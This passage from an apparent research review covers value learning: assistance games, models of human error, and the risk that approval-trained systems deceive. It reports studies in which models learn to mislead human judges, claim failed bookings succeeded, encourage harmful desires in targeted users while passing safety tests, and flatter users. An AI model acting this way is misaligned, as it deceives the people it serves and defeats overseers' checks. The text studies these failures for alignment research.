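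Another option is to have the AI system tell people what they can't see. Christiano and colleagues would train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, using the same internal calculations that predict the video. People can check its answers in simple cases, but two very different reporters would pass these checks. One would report, in human terms, what the system has inferred about the vault. The other would report what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, but the second fits the training data better where people have made mistakes. As with Nadia's two hypotheses, the training data don't show whether the system has learned about the world or about how it looks.

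### Ratings as evidence in a shared task

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed in 2016 that a machine should treat human feedback as information about its goal, never as the goal itself. Their *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is the original form of the assistance game. A person and a robot share one reward function, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and an objective θ that only the person knows. The robot has a belief about θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action the person takes. A rating is one of these actions. A high rating does not in itself increase the robot's reward, which depends on θ and on what happens in the world.

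Inferring values removes the incentive to manufacture approval. If the assistant hides Nadia's error message, she will approve with probability 0.95 whether she wants a working program or a clear screen. Her approval multiplies the odds between the two goals by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the assistant learns nothing from it. More generally, a Bayesian assistant can't plan to become more convinced of what she wants, because its later belief, averaged over the ratings it expects, equals its present one.

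The protection depends on a correct model of what Nadia can see. Suppose the assistant assumes that she always knows whether the program works and gives the wrong rating only 5% of the time. Each time she approves of a hidden message, the odds that she only wants the message gone rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, or nearly 7,000 after three approvals. The assistant will then hide messages for the same reason an approval predictor would, but it will also be sure that she wants this.

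People who know that a machine is learning from them can also choose actions that make their goals clear. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve the game for a Boltzmann-rational person who does this and a robot that expects it. In one example, the person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad, and at one point she waits. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as though it already knew her goal, and fails to work out what she wants. The robot that expects her to make her goal clear infers that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach by then if she wanted salad.

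In simulations with four recipes and fairly reliable people (β = 5), the person and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% with standard inverse reinforcement learning. With very noisy people (β = 1), the figures were only 29% and 24%. The simulated people behaved as the robot's model predicted, but real cooks may not. Fisac and colleagues also point out that more than one code between a person and a robot can work. Pressing a blue button could mean "bring me the blue object" or "bring me the red one", as long as both agree on the meaning.

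Later work has made assistance games much larger. Laidlaw, Bronstein, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for building tasks in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan while still unsure what the player is building. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish. This suggests that assistance games can be practical even with an enormous number of possible goals. But the players could see what the assistant had built, so the study doesn't test what happens when they can't see what it has done.

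People may also withhold approval because a proposal is too hard to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes, for example to a piece of software, which the user accepts or rejects. The probability that she accepts is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])),

where ΔV is how much the change would improve things by her own values, and d is how far it departs from what she has now. The function g turns that distance into an effort of checking, ρ is how much the effort puts her off, and κ is how decisively she responds.

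In their illustration, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d², and a change of size d is worth d to the user. She accepts changes of size 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.62, 0.5 and 0.18. An approval predictor would rank the smallest change first and the largest last, although the largest is worth three times as much to her as the smallest. It would give the same 0.18 to an easily checked change that she disliked. A model that separates value from effort can identify the large change as worth having, and might offer it in three pieces.

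Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, her response reveals most about ρ when the proposed change is one she is more likely to reject than accept. In the same illustration, proposing a change of size 3 gives about three times as much information as proposing one of size 2. An assistant that only sought acceptance would rarely make such a proposal. In simulations, a planner that considered how much her responses would reveal did better than simpler ones when the effort of checking was the main obstacle. Real users might lose patience with an assistant that makes proposals it expects them to reject.

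### Training on human ratings

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit mistaken approval. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward model, but the share that were correct hardly rose. On one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

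These results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

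In the original set-up, ratings did not depend on the state of the world, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The rerun suggests that if ratings depend on the truth and the model can find the truth, being right may be the easiest way to win approval. Similarly, repairing Nadia's program would earn the most approval if repairs worked 99% of the time. Hiding the message becomes attractive when honest work often fails and she can't tell.

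Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built such a case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user didn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.

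In another task, the model played a therapist to people with harmful desires. Even when only 2% of the users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while behaving properly with the rest. A developer who looked at average behaviour might see nothing wrong. Adding safety training did little to remove the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

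Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and the descriptions of the vulnerable 2% contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent, which must have made them easier to find. But users' ratings have since caused a milder version of the problem in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. The company reported that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom helped lead the work on simulated users, accept that training on users' ratings can have this effect, but doubt that the evidence shows the same for paid annotators' ratings.

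These experiments show that a system optimising approval can learn to deceive when deception increases approval. None of them tested whether a value model trained on the same ratings would do better. Support for value models on this point still comes from theory and from small simulations in which the researchers knew what the person could see.

### Which part of the world is the person?

Inferring values also requires identifying whose values they are. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human player's moves come from a human. Steiner objects that an AI system receives only a stream of inputs, and that the whole universe determines those inputs. If the system can model only part of the universe as an agent, nothing guarantees that this part will be a person.

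Nadia's ratings, for example, depend on her screen as well as on her, since she approves only when it shows no error messages. If we model Nadia alone as the agent, the screen is something that can deceive her. If we model Nadia and the screen together as one agent, that agent takes in error messages and reacts to them, and the best explanation of its behaviour is that it wants no error messages. The two value columns in her table can therefore result from different choices about what to count as part of the agent. We don't have to make this choice to predict approval, because we can predict the ratings without saying whose they are, but a system that maximises those ratings will still exploit the screen.

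Predicting more accurately won't give a machine the right boundary either. Steiner argues that we want the machine to model people roughly as people model one another, but that the most accurate predictor it could learn would probably work quite differently. The machine would need information from people about how they see one another.

Kosoy's protocol, PreDCA, tries to identify the user through cause and effect, without a reward signal. It first looks for *precursors*, which are agents that could have prevented the AI system from ever running. The person who switched it on is a precursor. Soto points out that precursors also include that person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.

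The protocol then has to pick out the user. It can do this by looking for the agent with the quickest two-way influence on the system. Nadia sees what the assistant displays almost at once, and the assistant soon receives what she types, while influence to and from the aliens would take longer. A rough model of humans from cognitive science would rule out the cat. Finally, the system infers the user's utility function with Kosoy's score for goals, using only what the user did before the system existed.

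The system can't tamper with the evidence because it is in the past. There is no rating to inflate, and changing Nadia's preferences now would not change what she did last year. Her past might also distinguish between the two hypotheses about her, if she spent years finding bugs when she could have silenced the messages. An approval predictor trained only on her ratings of the assistant would lack that evidence.

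The protocol exists only as theory. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier of agents, and worried that the definition of a precursor might have serious flaws. Kosoy also acknowledged that once the system was confident it had found its user, it would defer to her only as far as her inferred utility function required. An approval-directed agent would drop a plan if it predicted that Nadia would object. Under Kosoy's protocol, her objection would come too late to count as evidence of what she wants. It would matter only if her earlier behaviour had shown that she wants machines to listen to her.

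## Where a model of human error can come from

An assistant can discount Nadia's approval of a clear screen only if it has a model of when she is mistaken. Researchers usually write such models by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that such a model can't be inferred from behaviour alone, so some assumption has to come from elsewhere. People who accept this disagree about how strong that assumption must be. Researchers have tried to derive these models from recorded behaviour, neural networks that predict human choices, people's judgements of one another, and language models that have learned from those judgements.

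### Learning the errors from data

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example of the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A model with only random error can't distinguish between a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner and one who overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A model with the wrong systematic error may do more harm. An assistant using a model in which she overvalues the near future may infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and might delete her draft so that she can do it again.

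Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing one. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. A computer can learn how a person plans by adjusting the network's internal settings in small steps until the policy matches what she did. It can infer what she wants by adjusting the reward function in the same way.

They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This still allows a planner that seeks the worst result, paired with the reverse of what the person wants, so each version of their method adds a second assumption. One version assumes that the person is close to optimal, which they built in by training the network to imitate a perfect planner before letting it adjust to the person's behaviour. The other assumes that the observer already knows the person's rewards on some tasks. It learns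 the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards on the rest, much as Reddy and colleagues did with their Lunar Lander players.

Simulated agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, saw only nearby rewards, or underestimated or overestimated the risk of slipping off course. Each of these six kinds also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making 12 in all. The learner received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of the examples included the agent's rewards. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

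Shah and colleagues compared ways of inferring rewards from the behaviour of 12 kinds of agent. On average, a network trained to assume perfect planning earned 67% of the available reward, and one trained to expect Boltzmann noise earned 80%. A network that learned the planner earned 86% when its planner model started out near-optimal, and almost 90% when rewards were known. When it had to learn the planner and rewards together from scratch, it earned 3%.

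Their figures for agents that plan perfectly also show how little predictive accuracy can have to do with finding the right goals:

| Source of the planner | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | Share of available reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
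| Written by hand as an exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The network that learned from scratch predicted the agents' moves best but recovered almost nothing about their goals, while the exact planner predicted worst and recovered the goals almost perfectly. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, and a flexible network can probably learn which of them an agent tends to pick. That improves its predictions but does not help infer the agent's goals.

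One version relies mostly on the near-optimal start, and the other on the known rewards. Both assumptions are much weaker than a complete list of human biases, which is encouraging. But Shah and colleagues found that their networks lost far more by planning imprecisely than they gained by adapting to biases. The exact planner's 98% shows the size of that loss, although the same planner earned under 9% when the agents had unmodelled Boltzmann noise. Newer networks would probably plan better than those of 2019, but they would still need one of these assumptions, since the network without one could predict moves but failed to find goals.

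The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong. Shah and colleagues suspect that people have different biases in different areas of life. The student may plan her bus journeys well and her papers badly, and an observer who learned how she plans from the bus journeys would conclude that she likes missing deadlines.

### When mistakes are informative

An observer can still infer a person's values from her behaviour if the observer knows what kind of errors she makes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who has to merge into a lane with two other cars. A driver who looks far enough ahead merges between them however much she cares about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference from watching her. A driver who looks only a few steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she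 tries to overtake the car in front and goes off the road.

There were four possible reward functions, so the observer began with a probability of 0.25 on the right one. That probability was still about 0.25 after the observer watched a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but it was typically 0.50 after the observer watched one who planned three steps ahead.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small random worlds with ten states. They tried eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. For all but one of them (a distorted view of gains and losses), the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a rational one at some strength of the bias. They also prove that in some worlds an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behaviour but can identify it completely from a particular kind of irrational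 behaviour. Irrational behaviour can be more informative because a perfect planner acts the same way under many reward functions, and an observer can tell reward functions apart only when they lead to different actions.

In all these cases, the observer had the correct model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer use a Boltzmann model for an agent with a systematic bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. In many cases, the observer only needed the right kind of bias in its model, even if the strength was wrong. These results are a reason to look for a model of human error, even a rough one, but they don't show where to get it.

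They make the unusual suggestion of training people to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what to do. The observer would then know what error people were making, because they had been trained to make it. This might work for a driving lesson, but it won't help with the student's paper, where we need to understand the error she makes without being instructed to.

Chan and colleagues also explain that they used simulated people because experimenters can't learn what a real person wants without assuming something about her errors. If that assumption were wrong, any check of an inferred reward function against hers would be wrong in the same way. Shah and colleagues' grids avoid this problem too, because the researchers wrote the goals themselves.

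### Choices under uncertainty

Behaviour can also be more informative when people have to decide without being sure of the facts. Any official would release a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. If the traveller has symptoms and hasn't been tested, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against individual freedom. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) turned this observation into a set of theorems in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*.

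Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor knows. Let c be the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it, and 1 − c the cost of missing a real heart attack. The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c, and the expected cost of not treating is q(1 − c), so she should treat exactly when

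q ≥ c.

If c is 0.2, a missed heart attack is four times as bad as needless treatment, and she treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of having one. An observer can infer her values from the probability at which she starts treating. If every case is clear, with q equal to 0 or 1, she treats the sick and sends the healthy home whatever c is. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then recover c, even from unlimited data.

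With borderline cases, the observer needs at most about

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of δ of failing. Here p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 74 decisions. If only a tenth as many cases are near the threshold, it takes about 740.

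Laidlaw and Russell also allow the doctor to make mistakes. Suppose a patient's blood pressure suggests a 15% chance of a heart attack, but a heart trace raises it to 35%. A doctor with c = 0.2 who ignores the trace sends the patient home. An observer who thinks she read the trace will wrongly infer that c is above 0.35, which would mean she considers a missed heart attack less than twice as bad as needless treatment. An observer who knows she ignored it infers only that c is above 0.15. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows which evidence the doctor uses can recover c to within any error ε. Under a further technical condition, the observer needs only a list of the kinds of evidence she might be using, but the number of decisions required then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

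Several assumptions let the observer learn both a value and an error from the same decisions, which the impossibility theorems seem to rule out. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die. They also assume that the observer knows how likely a heart attack is for each set of symptoms. Most importantly, they assume that the doctor errs only in how she reads the evidence. She may ignore the trace or give it the wrong weight, but she then sets the best possible threshold for her values. If panic made a doctor set her threshold at 10%, the method would attribute that threshold to her values, because a doctor who valued lives highly could make the same decisions.

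Where we can accept those assumptions, an auditor could use the method to estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance. If the values differed, that would be evidence that the doctor applied different standards to the two groups. This is hard to show by comparing treatment rates, because one group may be more ill than the other.

### Large models of human choice

A large enough model of the many human errors psychologists have recorded might contain the missing theory. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Its developers started with Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101. This dataset contains 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Even Centaur's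 critics accept that it predicts well. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that it beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

Suppose a successor to Centaur could predict the graduate student perfectly. It would predict that she will start her next paper a month early, tell her friends it will take two weeks, and miss the deadline again. Its predictions would be the same whether she misjudged the work or secretly liked the rush, so they wouldn't show which was true. Christiano's complete table of what a person would do has the same limitation. Centaur's training doesn't separate choices that served the participants' goals from choices that didn't, because it rewards accurate prediction of both. The network that learned from scratch in Shah and colleagues' grids had the same fault on a small scale.

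Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, criticise Centaur on related grounds. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. They also point out that "bounded rationality" is meaningful only if the bounds are specified, and Centaur doesn't specify any. This is their most important complaint for inferring values, because knowing the bounds would let us say that the student wanted to finish on time and couldn't.

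The network is also very large for the data that it explains. Orr and colleagues count 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. Each parameter takes 16 bits and each choice at most about 5, so the model is more than 20,000 times longer than a plain list of the choices. By Dennett's test, which asks a description to be shorter than the data, Centaur on its own fails badly. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the parameters come from a language model that can do many other things.)

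Other language models can do nearly as well without Centaur's special training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compared several of them on a two-step decision task. All predicted people's choices better than a standard cognitive model did, and the difference between the best of them, Llama Maverick, and Centaur was not statistically significant. If systems with different training predict the same choices equally well, their accuracy is weak evidence that any of them works the way people do.

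Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than simulating a whole sequence of choices. A predictor is given everything the participant did up to that point, while a simulator has to continue from its own earlier choices. Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both ways. It predicted well, but the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from human behaviour.

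Researchers may still be able to use Centaur to find a theory that people can read. Its developers tried this on an experiment in which participants chose the better of two products from the ratings of four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The developers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found that people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. A rule that combines the two strategies fitted the data about as well as Centaur, with a misfit score of 71.7 compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule (lower is better).

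*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) took the idea further by having AI agents develop theories of choice from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with human participants. At least some theories carried over to people, despite Centaur's weaknesses as a simulator.

A readable rule for how people choose is closer to a planner than a 70-billion-parameter network is, but we still need a goal before we can say where the rule goes wrong. Suppose four experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first likes product A, the second and third like product B, and the fourth likes both and so makes no difference. The majority favours B, but the most accurate expert favours A. If the experts err independently, the evidence for A multiplies its odds by 9, and the evidence for B multiplies its odds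 by 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3. The probability that B is the better product is therefore only about 0.51, so choosing A is hardly a mistake.

We can do this calculation because the experimenters told participants to pick the better product. A participant who mainly wanted to finish quickly had good reason to follow one expert and ignore the rest. When psychologists call a pattern of choices a bias, they usually judge it against a goal they set in the laboratory, so they make the same assumption as Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards. Nobody sets the student's goals outside the laboratory. Centaur's developers also acknowledge that their participants came disproportionately from rich, educated Western populations, so a catalogue of errors based on this data may not fit other people.

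### People's judgements of one another

People separate wants from mistakes every day. The student's friends would say at once that she misjudged the work, and few would suggest that she likes missing deadlines. A machine could base its model of error on judgements like these. Steiner proposes roughly this when he says that machines should model people as people model one another.

Experiments suggest that these judgements are regular enough to model. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 experiments on inverse planning, people watched a figure move through a maze and judged which of several goals it was heading for. In the 2017 experiments by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, people used the food truck scenes to judge both what the student wanted and what he had believed about the hidden truck. In both cases, a model that inverts rational planning closely matched people's average judgements.

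*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a later experiment by Jern and colleagues that tested preferences more directly. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Taking X alone over a bag of two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking X over one other sweet. Another version replaced the sweets with electric shocks. Accepting one shock over two is weak evidence about which shock is worst.

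The version with sweets had 43 participants and the one with shocks had 42. Jern and colleagues compared the rankings with a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer the value of each item, assuming that the chooser is Boltzmann-rational. The correlation was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on how they measured preference. People therefore interpreted a stranger's choices almost exactly as they should if the stranger were close to rational.

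This could help a machine share our interpretations, but those interpretations may be false, because real people depart from rational choice much more than these observers assumed. The observers had no reason to suspect a mistake, though, since they saw a single choice between sweets by someone they knew nothing about. The restaurant stories of Evans and colleagues gave people such reasons, with a doughnut shop on the way to a café or a noodle shop that might be closed. People who read those stories did explain choices by temptation and false belief, and took these into account when judging what the person preferred. We seem to assume rationality by default and look for errors when the story suggests one.

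People also disagree. They split almost evenly over how to interpret Evans and colleagues' agent who ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A machine that took its model of error from those people would have to choose one interpretation or keep both. A close match between a model and average judgements can hide this kind of disagreement.

Cultures also differ in how they explain behaviour. In 1994, the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared reports of the same mass shootings in an English-language and a Chinese-language newspaper. The English-language reports put more weight on the killers' characters, and the Chinese-language reports put more on their circumstances. Judging whether behaviour came from character or circumstances is close to judging whether it was a mistake, though not quite the same. A reader who blames the student's missed deadline on a heavy teaching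 load will infer different wants from a reader who blames it on laziness.

Everyday psychology can be wrong even where everyone agrees. For example, hardly anyone would notice anchoring in their own decisions, and it took experiments to establish that it happens. So a machine that used only ordinary judgements would miss many errors that most people would want it to correct once they knew about them.

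### Language models as carriers of everyday psychology

Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they might supply an everyday theory of error without anybody having to write it down. Liu and colleagues tested the assumptions about people that such models have learned. They had the models predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles.

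When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, so GPT-4o overestimated how closely people follow it. The correlation between its predictions and the real choices was 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

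The models predicted no better without step-by-step reasoning, but they made different errors. The best explanation of GPT-4 Turbo's answers was that they sometimes took probabilities into account sensibly and sometimes ignored them.

Liu and colleagues then gave the language models Jern's 47 choices and asked which choice in each pair showed a stronger preference for X. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, its correlation with the closest rational model was only 0.74. So GPT-4o seems to have learned everyday psychology itself, including some of its departures from Bayes' rule.

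The assistant has apparently also picked up the mistaken expectation that people maximise expected value. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of $12 and takes a sure $5. An assistant with this expectation has to treat her choice as a mistake or look for some other want that would explain it. If she regularly makes such choices, it will settle on the second explanation, although she may simply have misjudged the odds.

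Someone who chooses a safe option over one with a higher expected value may have misjudged the options, or she may have judged them correctly and preferred to be safe. Liu and colleagues measure rationality by expected value, but a cautious person can depart from it without making a mistake. They found that language models predict people's choices badly in this task, but we can't tell from their data how many of the unpredicted choices were errors. They suggest training separate models, some to match how people behave and others to match what people expect of one another. Someone inferring values would want both, because the choices on which they differ are good candidates for mistakes. Deciding which of those choices are mistakes would still require judging whether caution counts as one.

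The models in those tests date from 2024 and are now well behind the best. Later work has mostly studied the choices language models make themselves. Bini and Jin (2026) gave several families of models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models responded more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These results don't settle whether newer models predict human error more accurately, because a model can make human-like choices without being able to predict that people make them, or predict people's choices without making similar ones.

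### Language models as test subjects

Chan and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what real people's true goals are. Language models can also help with this difficulty, because researchers can tell a model which goals to pursue and then check whether they can infer those goals from its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, does this with three openly available models, Gemma, Muse and Qwen.

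The models played three games with a scripted partner. In one they could contribute to a public good, in another they had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The researchers wrote 24 sets of instructions that told the models how much to care about their own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. They then inferred the weights from the choices, together with five kinds of imperfection: discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the previous action, and lapsing into a random choice. The probability of an action a in a state s is

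P(a | s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s)] + ε/n,

where ε is the rate of lapses, ω is how often the player plans only one step ahead, and n is the number of available actions. The terms p_full and p_one are Boltzmann choice probabilities under full and one-step planning, and they include the discounting and the habit of repetition.

The inferred weights correlated strongly with the instructed preferences, at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than fitting only the errors with preferences held at their instructed values, and generally better than fitting only the preferences and assuming near-perfect play. A model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another game at least as accurately as a model of a perfect planner with the instructed preferences.

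When the instructions told the language models to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.88 in the public-goods game and 0.99 in the game of shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game with the limited resource. The models may have cared less about the environment in that last game, or they may have cared just as much but played badly in a way that was not among the five imperfections. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, even though they knew what they had asked the models to do.

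The results also depended on how the researchers tested the models. Without any instructions about what to value, the models gave roughly equal weight to their own and the partner's earnings in standard one-off tests of preferences. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings. This gap remained in the final round, where there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sighted planning can't explain all of it. The problem resembles the one Infante and colleagues raised, since the students who valued the same mug at $3 or $7 also seemed to have different preferences depending on the question.

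The researchers acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. Part of the separation comes from their starting probabilities, which make any departure from full planning and consistent choice unlikely until a player's choices provide evidence of it. This is a weaker version of Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal, and it has the same problem. A player who errs in a way the model leaves out will tend to look like a competent player who wants something else.

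## How accurate the model of the person must be

Any model of human error will be wrong somewhere, and even a slightly wrong model might get a person's values backwards. If small errors in the model only ever led to small errors in the inferred values, they would matter little, and psychologists could improve the models bit by bit.

### Good predictions from the wrong goal

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans point out that if no setting of a model matches how a person decides, the setting that best predicts her actions may still give a very inaccurate account of what she wants.

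An observer can infer the wrong values by misjudging what someone did or what they knew. If a man hits back by reflex when attacked, it isn't clear that the blow reflects his values, but software that picks out actions from video has to count it or leave it out. If a woman wants to log in but has forgotten a short password, an observer who assumes she remembers it will conclude that she didn't want to log in.

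Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination as an example of a bias. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort and later brings a reward R. She puts it off until the ninth day. A consistent planner would do it on the first day or never. So after six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the reward wasn't worth the effort to Alice. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability.

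Suppose the reward R arrives two days after the work and Alice discounts with k = 1. Working today is worth −1 + R/3 to her, and planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + R/4, so she puts it off whenever R is below 6. On the last day she can't put it off, and she works if R is above 3. She looks indifferent for eight days, but the delay followed by work on the last day implies that R is between three and six times the disutility of the work.

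Long-term plans can mislead an observer even when the person has no bias. For example, a student might revise for 99 days and sit an exam on the hundredth. In one model, she enjoys revising, and each day she has a 0.99 probability of revising and a 0.01 probability of doing anything else. A second model correctly assumes that she wants to pass the exam but is slightly wrong about how often she rests, so it gives what she actually does each day, including sitting the exam, a probability of 0.9. The whole record then has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.004, under the first model and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, under the second. This makes the record nearly 140 times as probable under the model with the wrong goal. The model with the right goal would have to give each day's behaviour a probability of about 0.95 to fit the record better.

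Steinhardt and Evans accept that richer data would reveal the exam, because people revise differently when they have one coming. But they note that linguists once expected data to reveal grammar in the same way, and models that treated text as a plain sequence of words continued to predict it better than models with grammatical trees. Much of the available data is also unsuitable because it consists of snapshots of many different people. If a politician gains two points between two polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Snapshots of many students on ordinary days would hardly ever show the exam.

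### When a better model guarantees better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether an observer's error about a person's wants can be no larger than its error about her behaviour allows. They describe her wants by a parameter θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes her actions most likely. They measure the error in the model of her behaviour by the *KL divergence*,

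D = E[log(true probability of her action / probability in the model)],

averaged over what she does. It is zero if the model is exact.

Hong and colleagues first show that a tiny D does not guarantee an accurate inference about θ. In one of their examples, a person in effect sets a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 like the dark, people with θ near 1 like bright light, and the observer assumes they choose with Boltzmann noise. Suppose people who like the dark choose settings in a band around 0.99, a trillionth of the dial wide, a billion times more often than the observer's model predicts. They still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost exact. But if the only choice the observer sees falls in the band, the observer will infer that the person loves bright light. Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk could exist for any set of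 observations, as long as actions vary continuously.

They regard this as unlikely in practice, and the dimmer example shows why. The quirk affects exactly the choice the observer happened to see, which an observer would almost never see. With more observations of the same person, nearly all would suggest that the person likes the dark.

The second result is a guarantee. It requires the probabilities of actions to be *strongly log-concave* in θ, which rules out, for example, an action that becomes less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. If θ* is what the person wants and θ̃ is the observer's estimate, then on average

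(θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ 2D/c,

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. The reasoning, with plenty of data, is short. The observer's model fits best at θ̃, and log-concavity means that it fits worse at θ* by at least c/2 times the squared distance. But at θ* it is only D short of a perfect description of the person, so the squared distance can't exceed 2D/c.

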